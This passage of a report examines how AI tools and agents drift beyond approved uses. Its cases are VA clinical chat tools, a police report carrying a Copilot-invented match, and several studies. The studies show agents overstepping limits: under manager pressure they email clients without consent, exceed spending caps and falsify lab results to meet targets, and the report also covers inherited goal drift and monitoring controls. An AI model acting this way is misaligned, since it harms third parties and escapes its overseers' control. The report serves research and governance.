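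Kupor expects the official to consider the whole application, so this check is not enough. Kupor also lists sampling and quality assurance as ways to establish that a tool is accurate, so an agency might argue that good test results make up for the incomplete reading. Treating the use as high-impact is safer, because the rejected applicant has no easy way to find out about the overlooked attachment. Reading every application in full would avoid the classification, but it would use up most of the time the tool saves, so an official under pressure to fill posts quickly has a reason not to do it.

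Another difficulty is that an agency decides whether a tool is high-impact by describing how officials will use it, usually before they have formed any habits. That description may become wrong within months. Kupor's sample form for recording the decision commits the agency to revisiting it if audits show that the reviews aren't working as documented, but the form is optional and the commitment only works if someone carries out the audits. Kupor is clearer about a change of purpose. If an agency uses AI to analyse past hiring patterns and later applies the results to a decision about one person, it must assess that as a separate use.

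### Clinical notes at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to former members of the armed forces. Its independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), examined how staff use general AI chat tools in patient care. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that the department classified similar work differently depending on which product did it.

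The inspectors worked from October 2025 to February 2026, with a break of more than three weeks during a government shutdown. They read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health service and the IT office. They also sorted prompts (written instructions to the AI) that staff had shared, and searched the department's system for reporting safety incidents. In January, they published a warning about a risk to patient safety. They found that safeguards were missing but did not report that an AI error had harmed any patient.

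The department offers its staff two general chat tools that they can use with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters a prompt with clinical information, and the tool returns text, such as a draft note for the patient's record. During the review, neither tool could search the web, so their information was out of date. The health service has since told VA OIG that web search is on in Copilot Chat, which also changes the tool's inputs. Because these are chat tools and the clinician supplies the material in the uses that the inspectors describe, the case is good evidence of how drafts gain authority but little evidence about agents that act alone.

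Two employees had built an app where colleagues could share prompts for the two tools. It held 135 prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 of them (59%) as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 were for summarising and six had other purposes. Employees who share prompts are probably keener on AI than most, so the percentage doesn't show how common clinical use was across the department. VA OIG found that the department had no way to measure this. One internal discussion site about VA GPT had almost 11,000 active users over 90 days, which shows wide interest in the tool but not how people used it.

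The department was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts the notes.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Clinical notes | General work |
| Source of a draft note | The appointment, which it listens to | Information that the clinician enters |
| The department's classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| High-impact safeguards | Required | Not required |

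The safeguards for Scribe include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training, human oversight, a way for people to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. The department didn't apply these safeguards to the chat tools because it hadn't classed the tools as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts in the app did a similar job to Scribe.

Unlike Copilot, Scribe listens to patients, which raises separate privacy questions, and its only purpose is clinical. Neither difference explains why a note drafted in Copilot would need less checking for errors. Human review doesn't explain it either, because a clinician can correct a draft from either tool. Drafting notes isn't on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes, but the department had already decided that Scribe's notes met the definition of high-impact.

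Department leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed that users are responsible for what they do with the results. VA OIG called the analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, whereas these tools combine and transform their sources into new text, such as a medical record entry based on an appointment transcript. The leaders are right that users bear responsibility in both cases. But while someone who follows a link can see who wrote the page, a clinician who later reads the patient's record may not know that AI drafted the entry, and could then base treatment on it without ever having used the tool.

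To show what such errors might look like, the inspectors cite Asgari and colleagues (2025), who tested AI-written clinical documentation. They found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations, meaning invented content that the AI presents as fact. They judged 44% of the hallucinations to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences containing relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. These results show why a clinician has to compare a draft with the appointment itself, since reading the draft alone won't reveal what is missing. They don't give an error rate for VA GPT or Copilot Chat.

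The department knew that clinicians were using the tools in this way and helped them do it. Its AI teams gave presentations on AI in health care, published tips for writing prompts, hosted the collections of shared prompts and circulated instructions for clinical documentation with VA GPT. Yet one AI leader told VA OIG that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions." So the failure was in how the department classified the tools. Software that scans for unknown AI tools wouldn't have helped, because these were official products and everyone involved could see how they were being used.

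The classification also made the department less likely to correct itself. OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI for changes in how people use it, but the requirement doesn't cover tools that an agency has classed as routine, so such a tool can move into high-impact work without the monitoring meant to detect the change. A chief AI officer may reopen a classification at any time but first needs a reason to look at it.

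#### The case for low barriers

Leaders at the department cited policy to argue for regulating the tools lightly. One told VA OIG that the guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." This is a fair reading of OMB, which orders agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risks. A chat tool can help with thousands of tasks, most of them harmless. If every new prompt needed its own impact assessment, staff would wait months for help with routine paperwork, and some would probably turn to tools outside the department's control.

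The inspectors accept that the leaders' view was consistent with the memorandum's goal of reducing barriers, but object that it leaves out the memorandum's requirement for precautions in proportion to the risk. Agencies can reconcile the two aims by following OMB's guidance to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. The department could have skipped general office tasks and done one assessment of drafting clinical notes, which would have covered 56 of the 79 clinical prompts.

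#### Safety reports and the department's reply

The health service's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 submissions a year. VA OIG searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This doesn't show that the chat tools were safe, because the form had no category for AI. The AI lead at the department's patient safety centre said a manager might file an incident by what happened to the patient without recording that AI had played a part. The department also couldn't identify which records AI had helped to write, so it couldn't go back and check them for errors.

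In 2025, the patient safety centre asked for an AI category, but the request led to no formal decision. The centre's AI lead had met with the health service's digital office about AI only once, and the teams that introduced the chat tools for clinical use hadn't coordinated with the centre.

The inspectors made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs the health service:

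- Define which clinical uses of general chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
- Evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for tools such as Scribe to the chat tools.
- Build AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report incidents.

The Under Secretary agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. He or she promised performance tests before use, impact assessments, monitoring, training for particular uses and penalties for misuse. The patient safety centre is working on adding AI to the reporting system. The Under Secretary didn't say whether the department will class clinical use of the chat tools as high-impact, though the recommendation strictly required only an evaluation.

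VA OIG staff used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence for the review. They used standardised prompts that colleagues had evaluated, and checked the output against the sources. They concluded that this use wasn't high-impact because their teams don't use AI as "the principal basis" for decisions. OMB's phrase is "a principal basis", which is easier to meet. Whether their use counts as high-impact under OMB's wording depends on how much of the evidence they also read themselves.

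### A Copilot answer in police advice

On 6 November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any visiting supporters. A safety advisory group, a local forum where the council, police and other bodies discuss public events, had advised Aston Villa not to give Maccabi supporters tickets. West Midlands Police had recommended this to the group, and part of the force's written case came from Microsoft Copilot.

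Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, examined the advice for the British government. Cooke was then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, and the inspectors had about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings. The order of events matters for judging what Copilot contributed:

- **7 October:** The police brief the group in person. Cooke finds the main briefing materially accurate.
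- **10 October:** A police commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate and unbalanced statements about violence at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before.
- **16 October:** After another spoken briefing, which doesn't repeat those errors, the group advises the club to admit no away supporters.
- **24 October:** After public criticism, the group meets again. The police give it a written report with more inaccuracies.

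According to the written report, Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham in November 2023, but that match never took place. The chief constable told the inspectors, and later a parliamentary committee, that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report. Another person at the force told the inspectors that the claim about the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

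The invented match therefore appeared in the written report eight days after the group decided on the ban. It could still have influenced whether the ban stayed in place, because the chair intended to use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

The search result carried more weight than usual because someone copied it into an official police report, whose readers could reasonably assume that the force had checked the contents. Cooke found that some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence department, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke doesn't say what the force had approved Copilot for, so the case is better evidence of how an answer becomes the basis for a decision than of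 how a tool comes to be used without review.

#### How much the AI error mattered

The West Ham match is one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists in the report, and the only one the letter attributes to AI. Several others exaggerated the violence in Amsterdam or Maccabi supporters' part in it. For example, the police wrote that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police said someone had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal. Cooke attributes the errors to confirmation bias, saying the force expected trouble from these supporters and gave too much weight to whatever supported that view. Cooke also criticises the force for consulting local Jewish residents too late, keeping poor records, making unbalanced public statements and setting up a weak command structure.

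The parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about the Amsterdam violence also came from a Copilot query. These claims matter more than the West Ham match, because the force's view of events in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for recommending a ban. Senior officers later repeated the false information to the safety group and to the committee. Whether Copilot influenced the original decision depends on which claims it produced and when, and outsiders can't check the confidential evidence.

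On either account, AI added false material to a case the police were already inclined to believe. The Home Affairs Committee lists the AI-generated information as one part of a wider failure to carry out "even basic due diligence". Without Copilot, the force would not have had the invented match, but its report would still have been one-sided and too few people would have challenged it.

#### Where the investigation stands

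The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, opened an investigation in January 2026. In August, it announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct (IOPC, 2026). The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The former chief constable and the senior officer who led work on the report are under investigation over failures to check it. The IOPC stresses that these notices of investigation don't necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

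The watchdog also says the 24 October report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", which doesn't fit Cooke's dates unless the watchdog means the decision to keep the ban in place.

Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reported in September that the investigation was continuing and that West Midlands Police had barred AI from similar intelligence work. The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables introduce strong quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment made with AI. It also calls for new guidance under which members of safety groups would declare where they had used AI and always have a person verify its output. With such a declaration, the group in Birmingham would have known which parts of the police report came from Copilot, but someone would still have had to look up the match.

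## How pressure from managers and users widens an agent's work

Managers and users give more work to an agent that does its job well. Suppose a company approves an agent to draft replies to suppliers' questions about invoices. A buyer asks it to chase a late delivery, since that is just another email to a supplier. A month later, a colleague lets it send the reminders itself before going on holiday. Later, the head of purchasing asks it which suppliers to drop. Each request goes slightly further than the one before, and nobody compares the latest one with the original approval.

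Agreeing is also easier than refusing. Anyone who refuses has to tell a busy colleague not to use a tool that would finish the job in a minute, and a new review might take weeks. If something goes wrong later, the consequences may fall on a supplier, a customer or the compliance team, who had no say in the decision.

Limits on single steps don't stop small steps from adding up. In one experiment in *EAIR* (2026), a study of company systems with several agents, an agent could approve a payment of up to $20 by itself, but total payments over a simulated quarter were not supposed to exceed $40. The agents broke the $40 cap in 48 of 60 trials, 47 of them through payments that were individually allowed. They spent an average of $62.83 under mild pressure to meet targets and $71.96 under strong pressure, which included warnings from a manager. The experiment had no trials without pressure, so it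 can't show how much of the overspending the pressure caused.

Customers can pressure an agent too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into lower prices and free goods, and it cut prices to zero, bought a live fish and went broke. The agent already had authority over prices and stock, so this is closer to goal drift than to role expansion. But the customers had no authority over the agent and still got their way by asking repeatedly.

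### Function creep

Scholars of technology described similar changes long before companies had AI agents. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is supposed to do. In other words, people don't notice the change as it happens, the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should.

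Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds. The company could also use it to track attendance or check whether people are wearing face masks. Each new use looks like a small addition to existing equipment, but once the system records attendance, it can affect workers' pay.

Koops argues that such changes look linear but aren't. This helps explain why the purchasing agent needs a new review even though no single request seemed to call for one. It is more useful for a reviewer to compare the present use with the approved one than to measure only the latest step, which will keep looking small. Koops also points out that "function creep" is a pejorative term, and that using it calls for a debate about the change. That debate might end in agreement that the new use is fine.

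The concept of creep fits AI agents badly in one respect, because it assumes that a system has a proper activity to depart from. Kornweitz objects that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is how these systems normally work. The objection is even stronger for agents based on general language models, because nothing about such a model makes answering invoice questions its proper activity. The organisation therefore has to decide what the agent is for and write it down.

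Agents also differ from the systems in these examples because they can widen their own work. If a manager complains to an agent about lateness, the agent may look for something to do about it, whereas a gate wouldn't start tracking attendance in response to the same complaint.

### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the *normalisation of deviance* to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket. Shuttles had been returning with damaged O-rings for years, and a presidential commission blamed managers who had apparently broken rules to keep to the schedule.

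In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes starting from the same assumption and abandoning it after a year of studying the records. The supposed violations followed NASA's rules. When a flight had damage, engineers treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first of these decisions set a numerical standard, and after the next mission succeeded, that decision became a precedent for flying with the same problem again. Engineers and managers made these decisions together, and over time they accepted more and more damage.

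Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped this. Tight budgets and schedules had made compromises between cost and safety seem normal, and the organisation's structure kept the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious the problem was. Engineers argued for a day at the lowest level of review, but the top level covered the material in two pages and ten minutes. In *System Effects*, Vaughan finds the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, where the problem was foam breaking off and hitting the vehicle. NASA's reviews approved the drift in both cases.

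This explains, as function creep does not, how competent people who follow procedure come to accept a change. If an agent's first hundred supplier emails draw no complaints, people take that as a reason to let it send the next hundred without anyone reading them first, much as experienced users of Claude Code came to approve its actions automatically. A review may not help if the reviewer sees only a short summary written by the team that wants to keep the agent.

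The comparison with AI agents fails because everyone involved at NASA knew about the damage, while a company may not know that its agent has taken on new work. NASA inspected its boosters after each flight and recorded exceptions in signed waivers, so any disagreement was about what the damage meant. A company also has poorer evidence, because someone who receives an email they never agreed to may delete it. An agent can also exceed its limits in a single afternoon, whereas NASA's standards slipped over years.

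### An experiment with an invented asset manager

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested whether ordinary complaints from a manager could push an agent to communicate with people outside its permitted audience. The test used an invented Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, a compliance consultant two days a month and no security team. The agent could search a database of 415 made-up contacts, look up portfolios, read shared documents and send emails, which the simulation recorded but didn't deliver.

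The agent's job was to send quarterly performance updates to existing clients whom the firm classed as professional investors and who had consented to direct marketing. In the main version of the database, only 14 of the 415 contacts qualified. Marketing to people without their consent is a crime in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years in prison.

Voroshilov wrote two sets of instructions, the first with the task and all three conditions, and the second with only the statement that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". Voroshilov argues that small firms routinely deploy agents with instructions like the second set, and that only a compliance officer knows the real limits, but offers no survey to support this.

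The manager began by asking the agent to send out the client updates. Each time the agent reported that it had finished, the manager complained. The manager first said there were fewer recipients than expected, then that the firm had "hundreds of people in that database", and then demanded "a serious number by end of day". In three more messages, the manager described an unhappy partners' meeting and asked for one last try. If the agent asked whom to include, the manager told it to use its judgement.

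Voroshilov says that none of the messages gave permission for a breach, because none named a forbidden group or lifted a condition. Voroshilov is right about the wording, but an employee who had never heard of the three conditions might well take "use your judgement" as permission.

| Purpose in the instructions | Pressure from the manager | Runs with widened searches | Runs that contacted people outside the group |
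|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Stated | One request to contact people the firm hadn't spoken to for a while | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Stated | Two requests for livelier content | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Stated | Three complaints about numbers | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Stated | Six complaints about numbers | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Vague | Six complaints about numbers | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

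The paper's abstract doesn't match these results. It reports that the agent with a stated purpose refused six requests and breached in 2 of 15 runs, but the full results give 2 of 15 for three messages and 4 of 15 for six. The fair comparison, with six messages in both cases, is therefore 4 breaches against 13. This difference is still large, and if the instructions had no effect, chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in 400 such comparisons. The difference between two breaches and four could easily be luck, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer series of complaints causes more breaches.

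Voroshilov never ran the vague instructions without pressure. An agent that doesn't know the conditions might email the wrong people on its first attempt, before anyone complains, so the manager may not have caused some of the 13 breaches. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, makes this plausible. It reports a test in which Claude Code took unrequested actions 0.0% of the time when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and 17.1% of the time when the prompt didn't. The effect of pressure is clearest in the runs where the purpose was stated. In those, the agent widened its search in none of the 10 runs without pressure and in all 30 with repeated complaints about numbers.

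In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, including the 14 who qualified. According to the abstract, 94% of the 220 had no demonstrable marketing consent, but the appendix gives the number as 131, or 60%. The 94% is the share who were outside the permitted group for any reason, such as not being professional investors. The distinction matters because the criminal offence concerns consent.

### Why the emails looked fine

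The experiment measured two kinds of expansion. In a widened search, the agent drops at least one of the three conditions and retrieves people it has no permission to contact. In a completed contact, it emails them. When a purpose was stated, the agent often retrieved a larger list, examined it and decided not to use it. In one run, it told the manager that "the size of the database is not the relevant measure".

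A company that counted only completed contacts would therefore miss an early sign of trouble. But Voroshilov goes too far in saying the agent "assembled the means to commit a criminal offence in every run". The records were deliberately messy, and 22 people's status as professional investors appeared only in free-text notes, so an agent looking for qualified clients whom the firm had filed badly would also have to drop a condition from its search. The paper's claim that searches widened in "every pressured run" is also wrong, because they did not widen in the 15 runs where the manager asked for livelier content or made a single request to reach more people.

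The agent's choice of which condition to drop depended on the firm's records. In the main database, the agent dropped the investor condition, which raised the number of candidates from 14 to 94. Dropping consent would have raised it to 140. In another version, where only 8 people qualified, dropping the investor condition would have produced 19 candidates, and the agent dropped consent in all 15 runs.

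Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever condition is easiest to drop, regardless of its legal importance. Results from the main database don't support this, because the agent kept the consent condition there even though dropping it would have produced more names. It may have kept that condition until the alternative became nearly useless. Under either explanation, the same agent could break different rules at two firms with different records.

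Each email that went to the wrong person was well written and gave the correct return and benchmark comparison. A compliance officer who read all 220 might have approved every one, because the mistake was in the choice of recipients. Hong Kong's securities regulator tells firms to have a person review AI output in high-risk uses before it reaches the user. Voroshilov argues that this review can't catch the breach, which is true if the reviewer sees only the text. A reviewer who also saw each recipient's consent record could catch it.

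### What the four controls did

Voroshilov then added four controls to the agent with the vague instructions:

- **Purpose** repeats the permitted task and its conditions at every turn.
- **Permission** makes the search tool refuse any query that leaves out a condition.
- **Proof** keeps a log of what the agent was authorised to do and what it did.
- **Persistence** checks each action against the purpose just before it happens, and blocks it if it doesn't fit.

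With all four in place, the agent contacted nobody outside the group in any of 15 runs under the same six complaints. It reached all 14 qualified clients in 13 of those runs and fewer in the other two. In one of those two, it left out three people because their consent had no date.

The paper says that each control is sufficient by itself. To test a claim like this, researchers use an *ablation*, in which they remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. Voroshilov says the ablation removed each control in turn, but the results cover only two reduced versions:

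| Controls in place | Runs with widened searches | Blocked attempts to email the wrong people | Runs that contacted people outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, Proof, Persistence | 11 of 15 | None | 0 of 15 |
| Proof, Persistence | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 per run | 0 of 15 |

The evidence for Persistence is good, since it blocked every wrong email when used with only a log. But the agent kept trying and failing, so these runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under all four controls, and in two of them the agent never reached any clients.

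Purpose looks effective in the first row, where the agent never tried to send a wrong email and Persistence had nothing to block. But the original instructions with a stated purpose were also a version of this control, and they failed in 4 of 15 runs. Repeating the purpose at every turn may have prevented these failures, or the difference may be due to chance. No run used Permission without the other three controls. Proof can't be enough on its own, because a log doesn't stop anything, and Voroshilov says elsewhere in the paper that it changes no behaviour.

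The perfect scores are also not very surprising, because Permission and Persistence enforce much the same conditions that Voroshilov used to count breaches. The agent could hardly commit a breach unless the software failed. The results show that a small firm can build such limits cheaply once someone has written the conditions down and the database has a field for each. Such limits are harder to design for a purpose with no matching field.

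Voroshilov discloses other weaknesses. The main experiment used one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. The replication was two runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and both hit a 40-step limit. In one run, the agent had already contacted 28 people outside the group, and in the other it was planning to widen its search further. The firm and its records are fictional. Voroshilov wrote the manager's messages, judged the breaches alone, and designed the purpose control after seeing that a stated purpose worked. Voroshilov also has a commercial interest in AI governance consulting in Hong Kong. The code and logs are public, so others can check the counts.

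### Whether other models would hold

Two studies larger than Voroshilov's suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal to whether agents comply. Voroshilov claims in the paper's subtitle that deployment practice, "not model capability", determines compliance, but an experiment on essentially one model can't show this.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) tested twelve models in 40 workplace scenarios where breaking a rule would help them meet a target. The models' instructions stated the rules. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial but found only 30. MiniMax M2.7 changed the laboratory results of another 25 so that they would qualify. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20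 committed them in 62.8% of its runs. A company cannot count on the next version of a model being safer, because violations rose in four product families and fell in five.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a company chat. The instructions mentioned an environmental rule, and the suppliers who met it charged nearly twice as much. When the instructions said that the rule "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. They complied less reliably when the instructions said only that the rule existed.

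With this softer wording and a small, unlikely fine, an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever users ask restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. Okamoto and colleagues' results therefore support Voroshilov's finding that clear limits help, but weaken the case for relying on written limits alone. Urgency may also partly explain why a demand for results "by end of day" worked.

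The models were easier to catch than the agent that emailed the wrong clients. Their stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of violations, so someone reading their answers could have spotted the problem. When a user asked a model in neutral terms to double-check a choice that broke the rule, it often switched to a certified supplier.

### Habits that an agent inherits

Voroshilov started every run afresh, but a company's agent may carry a history of past conversations, including ones in which someone talked it into doing more. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such a history in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions, while stakeholders sent messages pressing it to do the opposite.

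Every recent model the researchers tested kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had given in to the pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the older model's direction. Others recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the fund experiments.

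This is the closest these experiments come to Vaughan's precedents, because past decisions shaped the next one even though the written goal hadn't changed. It also means that replacing an agent's model with a better one might not correct the old model's habits, since the new model could pick them up from the saved history.

The effect depends heavily on the setting. Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated emergency room, where the instructions told agents to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. This may be because the task was simpler, or because the models already tended to favor one of the two goals. The study measures whether agents follow their instructions, not whether the instructions are good, and in the emergency room giving in to pressure would arguably have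 been better conduct. The researchers also ran each experiment only five or ten times, and they gave agents a choice between two opposite goals, which is cruder than the choices in most office work.

Clearer instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini kept fully to the profit goal only after the researchers added a line saying that the goal covered existing investments as well as new money. But better instructions may not be enough for an agent that has already spent weeks on something else. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. If an agent's mailing list has grown too large, a firm may therefore need to clear the agent's history as well as give it a proper purpose statement.

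## How strong the evidence is that role expansion escapes review

The claim that some agents take on wider roles without a new review rests on a four-step argument:

1. Many agents start with internal users.
2. Opening an agent to outsiders, or giving it more authority, often takes no engineering work.
3. Organisations usually review agents at launch or when they release new software.
4. Therefore, some expansions escape review.

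The last step doesn't strictly follow from the others. Suppose half of all companies have agents that any employee can open to outsiders, and 40% of companies review agents only at launch. These could be different companies. The two groups must overlap only if their shares add up to more than 100%, and even then an employee would still have to open an agent to outsiders. The argument can make unreviewed expansion plausible, but proving that it happens requires a documented case.

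### Who agents serve

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and received 306 valid responses between July and October 2025. Their main analysis covers the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and 67 of these builders named their agent's main users. These were employees for 52% of the agents, external customers for 40% and other software for 8%. With so few agents, the gap between employees and customers could easily be due to chance.

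The researchers also interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Interviewees said they deploy internally first because mistakes do less harm there and colleagues can catch them. Yet only five of the 20 agents served internal users at the time, and the other 15 served "external enterprise users". Some of those users may be staff at a client company, so an agent that is external to its developer could be internal to the organisation using it.

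These figures are good evidence that many agents serve staff, but they don't show agents moving from staff to customers. The customer-facing agents in the survey may have served customers from the start, and the staff agents may never serve anyone else. To measure movement, researchers would have to follow the same agents over time or ask when each agent's users changed.

The interviews describe a planned move from internal to external users. A team that starts with employees because mistakes do less harm there has already thought about what could go wrong with outsiders. Pan and colleagues found that teams restricted external-facing agents more tightly, with fixed sets of documents to search, set sequences of actions and human approval at critical steps. If a team also assesses the agent for its new users, as GovTech did in its phased rollout, the expansion has not escaped review.

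However, careful teams are probably overrepresented. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, agent conferences and online courses, and most of the respondents who gave their job were engineers. A sales manager who builds an agent in an afternoon and sends customers the link is unlikely to have taken part. The researchers acknowledge the bias towards their own networks and describe their subject as "the leading edge" of practice. Companies including IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which both had employees among the authors, helped fund the research.

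The study also gives a reason to worry about unplanned moves. The interviewed teams prioritized output quality over security, and relied on restrictions such as read-only access and internal-only use to keep their agents safe. Of the 29 agents whose builders described their data, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive information. Opening such an agent to customers removes one of its safeguards and makes the consequences of a leak more serious.

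### How easily an agent's role can change

The second step has the best support as a claim about what products allow. Anyone with the right account can check whether Copilot Studio lets a maker remove a login or add a channel. An agent's authority can grow with even less effort, because staff only have to stop reading its drafts.

But the evidence that agents are easy to open to customers comes mostly from platforms that require no programming, while 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own agent software. To let customers use one of those agents, an engineer would probably have to build and release a new interface, which might well prompt a review. The argument depends on agents that start internally and are easy to open to customers, and the best study of who uses agents provides little evidence of how many there are. Custom-built agents can gain authority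 as easily as those built without programming, though, because people can stop checking their work just as easily.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports survey results that give mixed evidence on this question. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). When asked how much engineering time it takes to set up and maintain the way a typical agent logs in to other systems, half said at least a day, including 7% who said more than ten days, while 17% said less than a day and 32% didn't know. So connecting an agent properly often takes engineering work.

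Baron suggests that teams are tempted to take shortcuts to avoid this effort. In the same survey, 43% said their agents used shared accounts and 31% said agents worked under a person's identity. An agent with a borrowed account may already have access to the data it needs for its next job. For example, an agent using a payroll clerk's account could start answering questions about salaries without anyone granting it new access, because the account could already open those files.

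### When organisations review agents

The survey question closest to the third step is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consultancy Accenture. The Forum asked whether organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". In response, 40% said they review tools periodically, 24% said they review them once, 29% had no process and 7% didn't know. The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025, and the Forum kept 804 of the 873 responses after checking who was qualified to answer.

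More than half of the respondents therefore work for organisations that check a tool once or not at all. This fits the third step, but the question was about security before deployment, so the answers don't show what happens when a tool's use changes. "Periodically" is also an odd answer to such a question. If it means a check every January, an agent that someone opens to customers in February could run for eleven months before the next check.

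Practice may also have changed since then. The World Economic Forum reports that the share of organisations with any such process rose from 37% to 64% in a year.

The Cloud Security Alliance carried out Baron's survey for Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access. It also surveyed IT and security professionals on related subjects for Token Security and Zenity, which sell agent security. The Token Security results appear in an announcement, Cloud Security Alliance (2026), and the Zenity results appear in the Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Token Security and Zenity each paid for their survey and helped write the questions.

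| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron, for Aembit | 228, January 2026 | Applying the organisation's access rules to agents | 22% do so very consistently |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418, January 2026 | Finding agents that the organisation didn't know about | 82% found some in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445, September and November 2025 | Agents exceeding their intended permissions | 53% have had this happen |

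None of these results shows how often organisations review an agent again after its audience, data or authority changes. An agent that nobody knew about probably had no approved role to expand, so discovering such an agent points to a missed first review. Exceeding permissions is also different from taking on a new job, since an agent can do either without the other.

Approving an agent's actions is different from approving its role. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, and 20% didn't know how their organisation oversees AI decisions. An employee who approves each email an agent writes may never ask whether the agent should be writing to customers.

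A company can't notice a change in an agent it has no record of. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey for the identity software company Strata, found that 21% of organisations keep a real-time register of their agents. Another 32% keep records that aren't in real time, 32% plan to build a register within a year and 8% have none. Even a complete register would reveal role expansion only if it recorded each agent's approved envelope and current use as well as its name and owner.

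Another weakness of these surveys is that each respondent describes a whole organisation. A security engineer may not know that a business owner in another department reassessed an agent last month, especially if the owner reviewed the agent's purpose rather than its security.

The simplest form of the third step, that organisations review agents only at launch, is also too strong, because those that follow the Government of Canada's rules or IMDA's guidance should review them after launch too. A weaker claim, that a review after launch usually begins when someone reports a change, is easier to defend.

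### How far to trust the vendors' surveys

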